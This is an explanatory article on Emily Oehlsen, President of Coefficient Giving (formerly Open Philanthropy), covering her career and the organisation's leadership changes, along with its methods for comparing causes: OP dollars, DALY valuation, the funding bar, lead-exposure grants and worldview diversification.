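# Emily Oehlsen on how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, chooses causes and funds work on AI risk

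## Emily Oehlsen's career and her role at Coefficient Giving

Emily Oehlsen is the President of Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. She leads its work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and on preventing and preparing for pandemics, natural or engineered, which it calls biosecurity. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most of that money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient Giving to compare causes and recommend grants, so the people who run its portfolios have a large say in where the couple's fortune goes.

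Published descriptions of Oehlsen's job disagree, mostly because they date from different years. In July 2023 she became managing director for Global Health and Wellbeing, the portfolio that covers health, poverty, economic growth and farm animal welfare. An Open Philanthropy staff page online in April 2024 describes that job. In March 2025 the chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced that she was now President. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that she had overseen biosecurity since the middle of 2024, was adding AI that month, and would keep two science programmes, Scientific Research and Global Health R&D. Accounts that call her managing director or say she runs global health are therefore out of date.

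Otis Reid has probably taken over the two science programmes from Oehlsen, since he succeeded her in global health and wellbeing and both programmes sat inside the health portfolio on the organisation's old website. Her biography on VoxDev, a website on development economics, still lists them next to the Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio (AI, pandemics and other dangers to humanity as a whole). Coefficient Giving's current staff page, *Emily Oehlsen*, gives only AI and biosecurity as her present work. In his letter of March 2026, Berger likewise assigned global catastrophic risks to her and global health and wellbeing to Reid.

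### The organisation and its two halves

Tuna left her job as a journalist in 2010 to work out how to give away most of the couple's wealth. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she told Stanford PACS that most people advised her to follow her passions, but that this did not get her far. She and Moskovitz partnered with GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the few that do the most good per dollar, instead of hiring foundation staff. The joint project began as GiveWell Labs and was later renamed Open Philanthropy. *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (GiveWell, 2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017. Tuna says she always meant the research to serve other donors too, which is why the project never became a department of Good Ventures.

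Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, ran the new organisation and shaped most of its thinking. In 2021 he split the top job with Berger. According to *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky kept the work he called "longtermist", which covered AI, biosecurity and the effort to recruit more people to protect the long-run future. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, under the new label Global Health and Wellbeing. Karnofsky dropped the old label, "near-termist", because he thought it wrongly suggested that this half of the staff did not value future generations.

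Berger's half judged a grant by roughly how much it would add to health, measured for instance in years of life, or to wellbeing worldwide. It relied on evidence and track records, and expected to know within about ten years whether something had worked. Karnofsky's longtermist half judged a grant by how much it raised the chance of a very long-lasting good future, though he conceded that some of the key premises might not become clear for decades. His half later took the name Global Catastrophic Risks, and the two-part structure remained after both men had left their original posts.

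Oehlsen is unusual in having run both halves of the organisation. She came from the global health and wellbeing side, where results are easier to measure, as did Berger and Tuna, who are above her. Berger wrote in the 2026 letter that he spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Tuna has described a similar change of mind. This doesn't show what Oehlsen thought of AI risk before 2025, but three people with global health backgrounds now lead one of the main funders of AI safety.

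### From research fellow to head of a portfolio

Oehlsen has a first degree in international political economy from Georgetown University and a doctorate in economics from Oxford. The 2024 staff page lists an Oxford MPhil, while the current one lists the DPhil. She worked at the consultancy TGG Group, at Uber and at the AI laboratory DeepMind. In *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*, Berger describes her work at Uber and DeepMind as policy and research.

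She joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021 as a research fellow on the cause prioritization team of Global Health and Wellbeing. Cause prioritization means choosing which problems to work on by estimating how much good would come from spending money on them. The research fellows under Berger looked for new causes for his half of the organisation to take on. By March 2022 she and a colleague were running the team.

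Her next promotion followed from Karnofsky's exit, which took more than a year. On 8 March 2023 he began a leave of absence, planned for about three months, to work directly on AI safety, as he explained in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety*. Berger ran the whole organisation while he was away, and at about the same time Oehlsen became interim head of Global Health and Wellbeing. The arrangement became permanent that summer. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced that he was stepping down as co-CEO and becoming Director of AI Strategy, and that Oehlsen had been promoted to managing director.

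Both men cited the Regranting Challenge as the main evidence for her promotion. In this $150 million programme, launched in 2022, Open Philanthropy gave money to other grantmakers to distribute in fields they knew better. It was a response to the complaint that a company that does well ends up with more capital to invest, while a foundation that gives well has no more to give the next year than one that gives badly. The challenge tested one way to close that gap, which was to find effective funders and add to their budgets. The winners included the Gates Foundation, the Eleanor Crook Foundation and Tara Climate Foundation. According to Berger, Oehlsen ran the challenge, while her 2024 staff page says she helped to manage it.

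The results so far are mixed. The money given through the Gates Foundation supports a mid-stage trial of MTBVAC, a tuberculosis vaccine candidate that could become the first effective one used at scale in adults. Participants received the first doses in early 2025. The largest award went to Development Innovation Ventures, a unit of the US aid agency USAID that tests and expands cost-effective development projects. Berger rated its track record exceptional. The scheme was meant to reward good funders, but the upheaval at USAID in early 2025 halted the unit's work for reasons that had little to do with how well it gave.

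As head of Global Health and Wellbeing, Oehlsen oversaw more than $900 million in funding. Berger credits her with expanding into innovation policy, global health research and development, and global public health policy. In 2024 she also helped launch the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which pools money from several donors to reduce lead poisoning in poorer countries. It was the organisation's first multi-donor fund, and a year later the organisation used it as the model for its other programmes.

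### How AI and biosecurity passed to her

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy on 29 April 2024 to join the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He gave two connected reasons in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky 2024). He no longer did much grantmaking, and he didn't want anyone to think he did, especially because he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, a major AI company. He kept his seat on the board, at least for the time being.

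By then Howie Lempel was interim managing director of the Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio, a role that Berger described as parallel to Oehlsen's. Lempel had led Open Philanthropy's first work on such risks in 2014 and had since run two of its larger grantees, 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures UK. He returned at the start of 2024 and took the interim post within weeks. He and Berger wanted a trial period before making the appointment permanent.

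It never became permanent. Oehlsen took over biosecurity in the middle of 2024, and on 15 November Berger (2024) invited applications for Lempel's post in *Open Phil is hiring a leader for all our Global Catastrophic Risks work*. The advertisement, Open Philanthropy's *Managing Director, Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes a portfolio of about 45 staff and several hundred million dollars a year, whose head would make the final decision on most of its grants. The job covered both biosecurity and AI, but could be limited to AI if the best candidate preferred that. Applications closed on 1 December. Three months later Berger gave the AI work to Oehlsen, and the leadership team he introduced in the same announcement has no managing director for catastrophic risks. The simplest explanation is that he found nobody he preferred to Oehlsen, who already had half of the portfolio.

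Her promotion also changed the organisation's structure. People of equal rank had led its two halves, first Karnofsky and Berger and then Lempel and Oehlsen. Now Oehlsen led one half as President and, in Berger's phrase, the organisation's "second-in-command", while Reid ran the other as managing director. Tuna, who had been President until then, became Chair with the same responsibilities as before. According to *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025), a recruitment post by two members of staff, Oehlsen now oversees the full portfolio together with George Rosenfeld, who works below her. The post forecast well over $500 million in AI and biosecurity grants in 2025, with most of the growth coming from AI.

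### The change of name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the change to its work with donors other than Good Ventures. Tuna and Moskovitz were close to the rate of spending they would need to give away nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes, which left staff free to advise others. Demand for advice seemed high, since three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires had given away less than 5% of their wealth, and donors often told staff that they gave no more because they doubted they could find outstanding opportunities. The new name refers to a coefficient in algebra, which multiplies whatever is next to it. Confusion over the old name was another reason for the change. According to a staff member's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient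 Giving*, some journalists had mistaken Open Philanthropy for part of OpenAI, and some applicants had mistaken it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

Each programme area became a fund that outside donors can pay into. Donors can also ask for a custom list of grants or help in choosing a cause, and the advice is free. In March 2025 Berger described the usual client as someone with at least $1 million a year to give, but in its November announcement the organisation invited anyone looking to give more than $250,000. Outside donors supplied about 15% of the money the organisation raised or directed in 2024, and more than $200 million of about $1 billion in 2025.

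For Oehlsen, the immediate effect was mostly a change of labels. The programme that trains and recruits people to work on catastrophic risks now draws on two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, but its team and work are the same. The larger consequence is that donors to a fund decide which cause their money supports. If someone gives to the biosecurity fund, Oehlsen and Berger cannot move that money to AI, even if they come to think AI matters more. The forum post acknowledges that the split between funds may therefore drift from what the organisation would consider best. Good Ventures still supplied around four-fifths of the money in 2025, so the drift cannot yet have been large.

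Coefficient Giving could grow quickly. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported in September that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and that many people expected it to become a main channel for donations from people made rich by the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Independence from these donors will matter most on Oehlsen's side of the organisation, because her teams fund research into the dangers of the products that would have made the donors rich. Karnofsky had a family tie to an AI company and, for that reason, wanted no ambiguity about his role in grants.

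### What she has put on record

Oehlsen has left a short public record for someone with this much influence over grants. While in charge of global health, she published an article on philanthropic cause prioritization in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2024 and discussed the same subject on the podcast VoxDevTalks in July of that year. VoxDev also lists a June 2025 article under her name on new measures of industrial policy. The article, which has no direct bearing on her grantmaking, finds that rich countries are leading a worldwide surge in industrial policy.

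In the autumn of 2025, she and Berger co-wrote two blog posts on why the organisation funds work both to speed up the benefits of AI and to reduce its risks. Open Philanthropy (2025) led its November newsletter with them. The newsletter also lists recent interviews and talks by six of her colleagues, including Tuna and the head of biosecurity, but none by her. Readers curious about her as a manager have to rely on other people's accounts. In a footnote to the 2026 letter, Berger recommends an *80,000 Hours* podcast episode in which Ajeya Cotra, who formerly ran the technical AI safety grants, talks about working with her.

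## How Oehlsen compares health and income programmes

Oehlsen explained the method behind the Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio in "Philanthropic Cause Prioritization", her 2024 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. It covers programmes that keep people alive, make them healthier or raise their incomes. Apart from a short passage on farm animals, it leaves out animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, so its numbers don't apply to the AI grants she now oversees. The abstract, also published in Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024), begins with a foundation that has no favourite cause and wants the most "impact per dollar spent".

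Oehlsen compares programmes by their benefit per dollar when staff know roughly what each one costs and achieves. If a field is too unfamiliar for that calculation, staff ask how important, neglected and tractable the problem is. She treats these questions as a rough substitute for the calculation, not as goals in their own right.

### Equal marginal returns

Suppose a grantmaker wants to save children's lives and can pay for malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa or cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, while tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. A year of preventive malaria drugs costs $5 to $6.50 per child. The grantmaker therefore starts with malaria and funds the best opportunities first. As those run out, each further dollar saves fewer lives, until a dollar spent on cancer treatment would do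 as much good. From then on, the grantmaker should fund both.

Economists call this equalising marginal returns. Once the last dollar in every field does the same amount of good, nobody can improve the total by moving money between fields. The budgets can still be very unequal, and in this example malaria would get far more than cancer treatment. Oehlsen notes that no existing philanthropy is rich enough to reach the point where another dollar does as much good in cancer treatment as in malaria.

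Oehlsen counts changes in the probability of survival and the years of life gained. This addresses the possible objections that cancer treatment may prevent a certain death while malaria drugs remove only a small risk, and that a child saved from malaria may soon die of something else. Life expectancies differ between countries, but much less than the cost of preventing a death does.

### The OP dollar

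To compare a vaccine with a programme that raises wages, staff need a common unit. One OP dollar is the benefit of raising the income of a person on $50,000 by $1 for one year. When Open Philanthropy adopted the unit, $50,000 was roughly American GDP per head. The value of any income gain in OP dollars is then:

value = $50,000 × people × ln(1 + proportional income gain) × years

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone, and an extra dollar is worth 100 times more to someone earning $500 a year than to someone earning $50,000. Doubling one person's income for a year is worth $50,000 × ln(2), or about $35,000 OP, whatever the starting income. Giving 100 people a 1% raise is worth more, nearly $50,000 OP, because each extra dollar is worth less as a person's income rises.

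Oehlsen measures health in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Researchers give each illness a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death) and multiply it by how long the illness lasts. Chickenpox has a weight of 0.006 and severe malaria 0.113. She values each DALY averted at $100,000 OP, about as much as doubling someone's income for three years.

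That exchange rate comes from a 2021 technical post for Open Philanthropy by Peter Favaloro and Alexander Berger, who doubled the previous figure of $50,000. They looked at what people say in surveys they would give up to reduce their risk of dying, and at what people actually give up, such as pay when they take a safer job. Most estimates value one more year of life at between half a year's income and ten years' income. The evidence from poor countries is thin and contradictory. One study in rural Bangladesh implied about 62% of a year's income, and one in China implied about seven years' income. The most relevant evidence is probably a survey of poor families in rural Ghana and Kenya, which GiveWell commissioned because they resembled the people its charities help. The families' answers implied 2.1 to 3.8 years of income.

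Research on life satisfaction suggests an even higher value. On one harmonised scale, a person near the global poverty line would need about 64 times as much income to be twice as satisfied with life, which would make a healthy year worth about $200,000 OP. Favaloro and Berger chose a lower value because they wanted to stay close to GiveWell's weights and avoid a large change that they might have to reverse. They admitted that any exact number was fairly arbitrary.

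Oehlsen also thinks $100,000 may be too low. She calls it a conservative choice, since most of the portfolio already went to health and a higher value would favour health further. But if the true value is higher, using $100,000 makes grants that raise incomes look better than they should compared with grants that save lives.

The number of years staff count as lost when a young child dies matters nearly as much. The Global Burden of Disease, the international study that supplies most DALY figures, counted more than 84 years for a death before age five. Kenyan life tables gave 68, and GiveWell's moral weights implied about 51. Favaloro and Berger followed GiveWell. At $100,000 OP a year, preventing the death is then worth $5.1 million OP instead of at least $8.4 million OP.

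### The bar

Staff divide a grant's benefit in OP dollars by its cost in ordinary dollars. They fund the grant if they expect the result to exceed the bar, which is their estimate of what the last dollar they spend will achieve. Otherwise, they keep the money for something better.

Oehlsen's article cites a bar of 1,000, the figure from 2021. At that level, a healthy year of life can cost at most $100. Raising 1,000 people's incomes by 10% for a year is worth about $4.77 million OP, so it can cost at most about $4,770, or $4.77 a person. If those people live on $500 a year, each gains $50, so the programme has to produce more than ten dollars of income for every dollar spent. Cash transfers cannot do that, because a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year scores only 100, a tenth of the bar. This is a large part of the case for research and policy work, where a small grant can affect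 much larger sums.

The 1,000 figure was already out of date when the article came out. The table shows the bar each time it changed and the highest price it allowed for a healthy year of life.

| Period | Bar | Maximum cost of a healthy year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | about 100 | $500 |
| 2019 | about 1,000 | $50 |
| November 2021 | about 1,000 | $100 |
| October 2023 | about 2,100 | $48 |
| December 2025 | about 2,000 | $50 |
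| July 2026 | about 1,000 | $100 |

Open Philanthropy first based its bar on cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, which it considered a good use of money that would always be available. It moved the bar to 1,000 in 2019 because GiveWell's charities seemed to offer about that much and still needed funding. The price of a healthy year doubled in 2021 because the value of a DALY doubled. The bar itself then doubled, which Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) attributes to falling assets, changes in how the organisation divided its money, and the discovery of better opportunities.

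In July 2026 the organisation went back to 1,000, mainly because it expected much more money for global health in future, both from Good Ventures and from other donors. It argued in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that spending more now would fund cheap ways of saving lives before other donors did, and would give charities time to grow. A lesser reason was that advanced AI, if handled safely, might make everyone much richer and reduce the need for aid. Coefficient Giving admits that the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive.

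The unit is now called the "$CG", but only its name has changed. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* still values a healthy year at about 100,000 $CG, although it gives the old bar of 2,000.

Coefficient Giving's new bar is still lower than GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving estimates that its bar of 1,000 corresponds to about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell (2026) put its bar at 6 in May. On those figures, GiveWell's last dollar does about a third more good than Coefficient Giving's, so by Oehlsen's rule money should keep moving to GiveWell. Coefficient Giving accepts this, and if GiveWell does not lower its bar, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or sending GiveWell more money.

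### Importance, neglectedness and tractability: the case of lead

No one can calculate the return on a programme that doesn't exist yet. Oehlsen uses lead poisoning to show how the three tests work in a new field.

Lead was important. The Global Burden of Disease estimates for 2019 attributed about 900,000 deaths and 22 million DALYs a year to it, more than 95% of them outside high-income countries. That put lead between HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis as a cause of death. In poorer countries with adequate data, 49% of children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. In Flint, Michigan, the site of a national scandal over lead, the share was about 12% in 2006 and 3% in 2016.

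Oehlsen suspected that the 2019 figures were too low, partly because the model set the "safe" level of exposure too high and left out harms such as stillbirths. Later estimates support her. Partial results for 2021 gave 1.57 million deaths, and a World Bank study gave 5.5 million. According to Bowthorpe (2026), in *Lead exposure a far bigger risk to heart health than realised*, the Global Burden of Disease now attributes 3.5 million deaths in 2023 to lead, almost 6% of all deaths. Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* reports that lead has risen from 18th to eighth among risk factors for death. The rise mostly reflects a new view of how lead affects the heart, so it is little evidence of whether people are taking in more lead.

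Few funders were working on lead exposure. Oehlsen estimated spending on it at $10–15 million a year, counting only channels that Open Philanthropy might also fund. She put philanthropic spending at about 45 cents per DALY lost, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis and at most a thousandth of that for cancer. A low ratio suggests that others may have missed cheap opportunities, though it doesn't prove that more money would help. She also looks for people whom markets and elections serve badly, such as would-be immigrants, who cannot vote on the rules that keep them out.

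Oehlsen finds tractability the hardest test to apply because most causes fall in a vague middle range. Her best evidence on lead comes from Bangladesh, where traders used lead chromate to brighten turmeric. Researchers traced the source, tested samples in markets and pressed suppliers to stop, and the government fined offenders. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to none in 2021. People could still have been getting lead from other sources, but a later study found that blood lead had fallen by roughly 30%, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. The organisation now gives less weight to tractability than it once did, and more to importance, because problems that look hopeless can become tractable within a few years.

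### What the Lead Exposure Action Fund has done

Open Philanthropy had some experience with lead before it launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF) in September 2024, though less than Oehlsen's article implies. A footnote in the article credits Open Philanthropy with an $8 million grant to the charity Pure Earth in 2021. GiveWell's *Pure Earth* shows that Open Philanthropy supplied $2.13 million of that and another fund supplied most of the rest.

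The Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF) began with $104 million in commitments from the Gates Foundation, Good Ventures and others. According to *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund*, the philanthropist Lucy Southworth had suggested a pooled fund, and the plan was to allocate the money by the end of 2027. Open Philanthropy contributed $20 million, according to its grant page *LEAF*. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2024* (Oehlsen, Mousa and Simonson, 2025) reports that early grantees helped to establish the Partnership for a Lead-Free Future, which brings governments and private groups together to reduce exposure in poorer countries.

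In its first year the fund deployed $42 million, more than three times the field's previous annual spending. Rethink Priorities' *Global lead exposure report* (2022) had estimated that charities could productively use $5–10 million more a year, and that $25 million was possible but unlikely within five years. LEAF has shown that a funder can deploy far more than that. It is harder to tell whether grantees can use the larger sum equally well, and finding out will take longer.

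Some of the newer money addresses gaps in the evidence. In mid-2026, Bonnifield's *CGD Lead Poisoning Update* invited applications for up to $5 million in research grants from the Center for Global Development and Coefficient Giving. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) and Coefficient Giving are jointly funding work on lead paint rules in seven countries, including Honduras and Mongolia. Bloomberg Philanthropies also has a lead initiative. Lead is less neglected than when Oehlsen wrote, but the old spending plus $42 million is still only about $2.50 per DALY on the 2019 burden.

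Once a field has real proposals, staff return to the calculation. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) includes the calculation for a grant to validate a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff gave the scanner a 50% chance of becoming an official reference method. They guessed that paint causes 5% of the lead burden in poorer countries, that countries with 20% of the burden would adopt the scanner, and that adoption would cut the harm from paint there by 32%. Multiplying these figures gives an expected 0.16% reduction in the total burden.

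Staff valued that burden at about $2.3 trillion OP by multiplying 117 million births a year by an average of 5 micrograms per decilitre and $3,900 OP in lost income and health per microgram. The reduction was therefore worth about $3.6 billion OP a year. Staff gave the scanner's developers 10% of the credit, assumed the grant would bring the scanner forward by eight years, and claimed 80% of the developers' share. This left a benefit of $2.3 billion OP, which they divided by the project's cost of about $350,000 to get a score of around 6,500.

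Changing any one guess to a pessimistic value left the score above the bar, which was then about 2,000. But if the scanner's chance of approval, its adoption, its effects on licensed and unlicensed paint makers, and the developers' credit were all at the low end of the staff's own ranges, the score would be about 650. Using the high ends would raise it by much more, so the grant may well have been a good bet, but the estimate of 6,500 is much less certain than it looks.

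### How far to trust the numbers

Oehlsen lists many of these problems herself. Studies of lead are often small, may not separate its effects from those of poverty, and seldom cover the people Open Philanthropy wants to help. Nobody has a good estimate of how much each source contributes to lead in the blood, so a funder could spend heavily on paint where cookware or spices matter more. Better drugs for removing lead from the body might make today's prevention less valuable. More generally, she thinks the method may favour small improvements over transformative ones, and may miss basic science whose uses nobody can foresee. Staff struggle to count indirect and distant effects, or to tell what a charity would have done without their money.

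She also discussed the organisation's mistakes in her VoxDevTalks interview with Tim Phillips. The published summary of *Maximising impact* (2024) mentions that Open Philanthropy "still sometimes gets it wrong" but gives no examples.

Critics of DALYs object to the weights, which come from surveys of the general public. People who have never had a condition may misjudge it, and one small study found that the public gave less weight than patients did to trouble with everyday activities, relative to trouble with walking. The weights also leave out the grief of relatives. Oehlsen accepts the criticism but keeps the measure because it covers hundreds of conditions in the same way. If staff corrected the figure for one disease after studying it closely, they would not know how many others needed the same correction. This defence, though good when all the errors run in the same direction, is weaker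 when the measure gets some illnesses more wrong than others.

A deeper objection to log utility is that many economists doubt one person's gain can be compared with another's at all. Oehlsen knowingly departs from them. She is willing to add up gains and losses across people, and argues that explicit trade-offs force a funder to confront its biases. A foundation that chooses between vaccines in Congo and housing in New York makes such a comparison anyway.

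Someone who accepts the comparison can still dispute how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. In a logarithmic model, a dollar is worth 100 times more to a person who is 100 times poorer. If the value fell faster, the dollar could be worth 10,000 times more to that person, and cash transfers would easily clear the bar. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, defends the logarithmic model with two studies. Kahneman and Deaton found that self-reported wellbeing rises roughly in line with the logarithm of income, and Chetty found that workers' responses to wage changes fit a nearly logarithmic curve. But Kahneman and Deaton studied Americans, who live on far more than $500 a year.

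Staff do check some of their guesses. Hickman reports on a review of about 1,000 predictions, in which events that staff had rated 40% likely happened about 35% of the time. That is a good record, but it covers only events that someone can observe. Many scores depend heavily on how much sooner something happens because of a grant, and no one can observe what would have happened without it. By default, staff assume five years. When Open Philanthropy reviewed a grant for testing a cholesterol drug against tuberculosis, staff cut its chance of success from 40% to 30%. They had first allowed eight years for the trials, and now expected widespread use to take 18. They also decided that their money had brought the drug forward by three years instead of one, which outweighed the other two changes.

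GiveWell provides the most useful outside check, because its researchers have scored a sample of the organisation's grants using their own methods. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's scores for its own grants were 1.27 times as high as GiveWell's. In 2025, with different grants and different researchers, they were about three times as high. The two organisations agreed closely on GiveWell's own grants, so they disagree mostly about research and policy, where staff have to guess at success rates and how long a benefit will last. Coefficient Giving responded by giving both sets of researchers equal weight and adjusting its conversion between the two scales. A threefold gap is larger than the twofold difference between a bar of 2,000 and a bar of 1,000. A policy grant that Coefficient Giving scores at 2,500 could score around 830 on GiveWell's assumptions, below even the reduced bar.

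## How money is divided between causes that resist comparison

The method in Oehlsen's article needs an exchange rate between the things it compares. There is enough evidence to set a rough rate between health and income, but nobody has similar evidence on how to trade a child's life against a hen's time outside a cage. The organisation therefore divides its money among several worldviews, a practice it calls worldview diversification. Each worldview is a set of moral and factual assumptions that makes one kind of giving look best. The organisation compares grants mainly within each worldview.

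### Where a common unit fails

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) illustrates the problem by comparing malaria nets with campaigns pressing companies to give up eggs from caged hens. GiveWell estimated that nets saved a year of human life for about $100, and Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life gets 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's would conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the nets. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as highly would still favor the campaigns by a factor of 100, while someone who thinks hens don't matter would see no value in the campaigns. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right weight fell in the narrow range where the two come out about equal.

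Averaging over the possibilities doesn't solve this, because the average depends on which species serves as the unit, as Karnofsky pointed out in a January 2018 update for Open Philanthropy. Suppose a person is equally likely to matter 100 times as much as a hen or a million times as much. Measured in people, a hen is worth either 1% of a person or almost nothing, and the average is about 0.5%. Measured in hens, a person is worth either 100 or a million, and the average is about 500,000, which makes a hen worth 0.0002% of a person. The same beliefs give answers that differ by a factor of 2,500. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to measure in people, but knew of no principle for choosing.

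He also thought the calculation was unfair to people who give animals no weight because they distrust numerical guesses about things nobody understands. A funder who uses such guesses to settle the matter has already decided that these people are wrong.

Catastrophic risks raise a similar difficulty if future generations count. Karnofsky saw an over 10% chance that he would one day consider preventing extinction at least a trillion times more valuable than counting lives saved today would imply. A value that large outweighs everything else in the calculation, even at a low probability. But the organisation also believes that AI and engineered pandemics threaten people alive now. Berger (2024) explains in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that this is why it stopped calling this portfolio "Longtermism".

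If only people alive now count, the ordinary unit can in theory measure the value of reducing extinction risk. Suppose extinction would take 30 healthy years from each of 8 billion people. At a bar of 1,000, it would be worth paying $24 million to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. But nobody can tell whether a particular $24 million grant reduces it by that much, by far more or not at all.

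### The arguments over splitting the money

Karnofsky's first argument for splitting the money was that returns diminish. He guessed that ten times as much money for a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. If grants under one of ten worldviews did five times as much good as grants under each of the other nine, splitting the money equally would produce 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best worldview would produce 5 × 2 = 10.

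On the same assumptions, splitting the money is no longer worthwhile once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably defeat the argument for splitting. His own figures imply a 100-fold gap for anyone who thinks a hen matters even 1% as much as a person.

The blogger Michael Dickens (2016) made this objection in *How Should a Large Donor Prioritize Cause Areas*. He compared the hen campaigns with a grant for criminal justice reform. By Open Philanthropy's estimates, the grant prevented a year in prison for every $29, and the campaigns prevented 38 to 250 years in a cage for every $1. The grant did at least as much good per dollar only if a year in prison is at least 1,100 times as bad as a year in a cage. Dickens argued that returns on animal work would have to fall about a thousandfold before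 criminal justice became the better choice, and he did not expect that to happen until the whole field had grown at least tenfold. He concluded that a large funder should back a few causes, or even one. Open Philanthropy spun off its criminal justice programme in late 2021, but it presented the move as an experiment in giving mature programmes more autonomy.

Dickens and Karnofsky agreed that a funder shouldn't spread its money merely to avoid the risk of achieving nothing. They disagreed more about how sure a funder can be of its values. Dickens considered a rule that divides money between moral views in proportion to the funder's confidence in each, so that someone 90% confident in one view and 10% in another would split the money 90/10. He had doubts about the rule, and thought it would direct only small sums to people alive today, because he was confident that animals and future generations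 matter. But a funder equally confident in two views would give half its money to each under the same rule.

Karnofsky's other main argument starts from that uncertainty. He imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would become rich. They might agree that whoever became rich would fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By his figures, that person would give up about half of the good they could have done by their own standards, and everyone else would gain a great deal.

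By 2018 Karnofsky had a plan to divide the money into separate "buckets", each with its own bar for funding. The size of a bucket would depend on how plausible staff found the worldview behind it and how much was at stake if that worldview was right. It would also depend on agreements the worldviews might have made if they were people, such as giving more money to the long-term future if the danger of collapse turned out to be unexpectedly high. Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of the money for the long-term future and about 10% for "straightforward charity", mostly through GiveWell. The funders of Good Ventures would decide, with advice from staff.

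Coefficient Giving now relies less on the argument from diminishing returns. Its current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, mainly argues that there may be no neutral scale for comparing moral outlooks. Staff therefore divide money largely by how credible they find each worldview. The organisation accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard, and says it has no "precise formula". This defence is harder to attack with numbers, since a thousandfold gap means little without a shared scale. It is also less useful for setting budgets, because it does not settle whether animals should get 5% of the money or 50%.

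### Outlier opportunities and farm animals

The 2018 update also contains the outlier opportunities principle, which Oehlsen quotes. If a funder finds two worldviews plausible, it should accept a modest, ordinary loss under one in return for an unusually large gain under the other.

In Karnofsky's example, a funder has $100 million to divide between cage-free reforms and GiveWell's top charities. Each dollar spent on the reforms improves 1,000 chicken-years, which count as five human years if a chicken's year is worth 0.5% of a person's. The charities need $500 to improve one human year by as much, so the reforms look 2,500 times better. Then the funder finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. Per dollar, that is 1,000 times as good as the charities but less than half as good as the reforms. A funder who followed the calculation strictly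 would reject the treatment, but Karnofsky would fund it because it takes only 1% of the budget away from the animals.

He admitted that it was unclear how to apply the principle. He suggested that the first money spent under any worldview might often qualify, because it pays for staff and the very best grants. That is a reason to start a programme, but it doesn't determine how large the programme should become.

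Oehlsen uses the principle to explain why Open Philanthropy funds work on farm animals. American animal shelters and rescue groups raise about $2.8 billion a year, or $431 for each of the 6.5 million animals they take in. Farm animal groups raise about $90 million for work in the United States, or about one cent for each of the 10 billion animals farmed there in a year. Most of these animals live only briefly, so she also calculates the amount per animal alive at any one time, which is about four cents. Shelter animals still get more than 10,000 times as much per animal. She also considers the problem tractable because funders can support campaigns for corporate pledges or research into alternatives to animal products.

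The comparison between dogs and chickens is good evidence that donors neglect farm animals, but it exaggerates the difference in need, because a shelter has to house and feed each dog, while one company's pledge can change conditions for a huge number of hens. It also doesn't show that helping chickens does more good than treating tuberculosis. Oehlsen calls choosing between those two extremely difficult. She argues only that helping farm animals may relieve much more suffering because there are so many of them, even if each can suffer only a small fraction as much as a person.

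### Should animals get most of the money?

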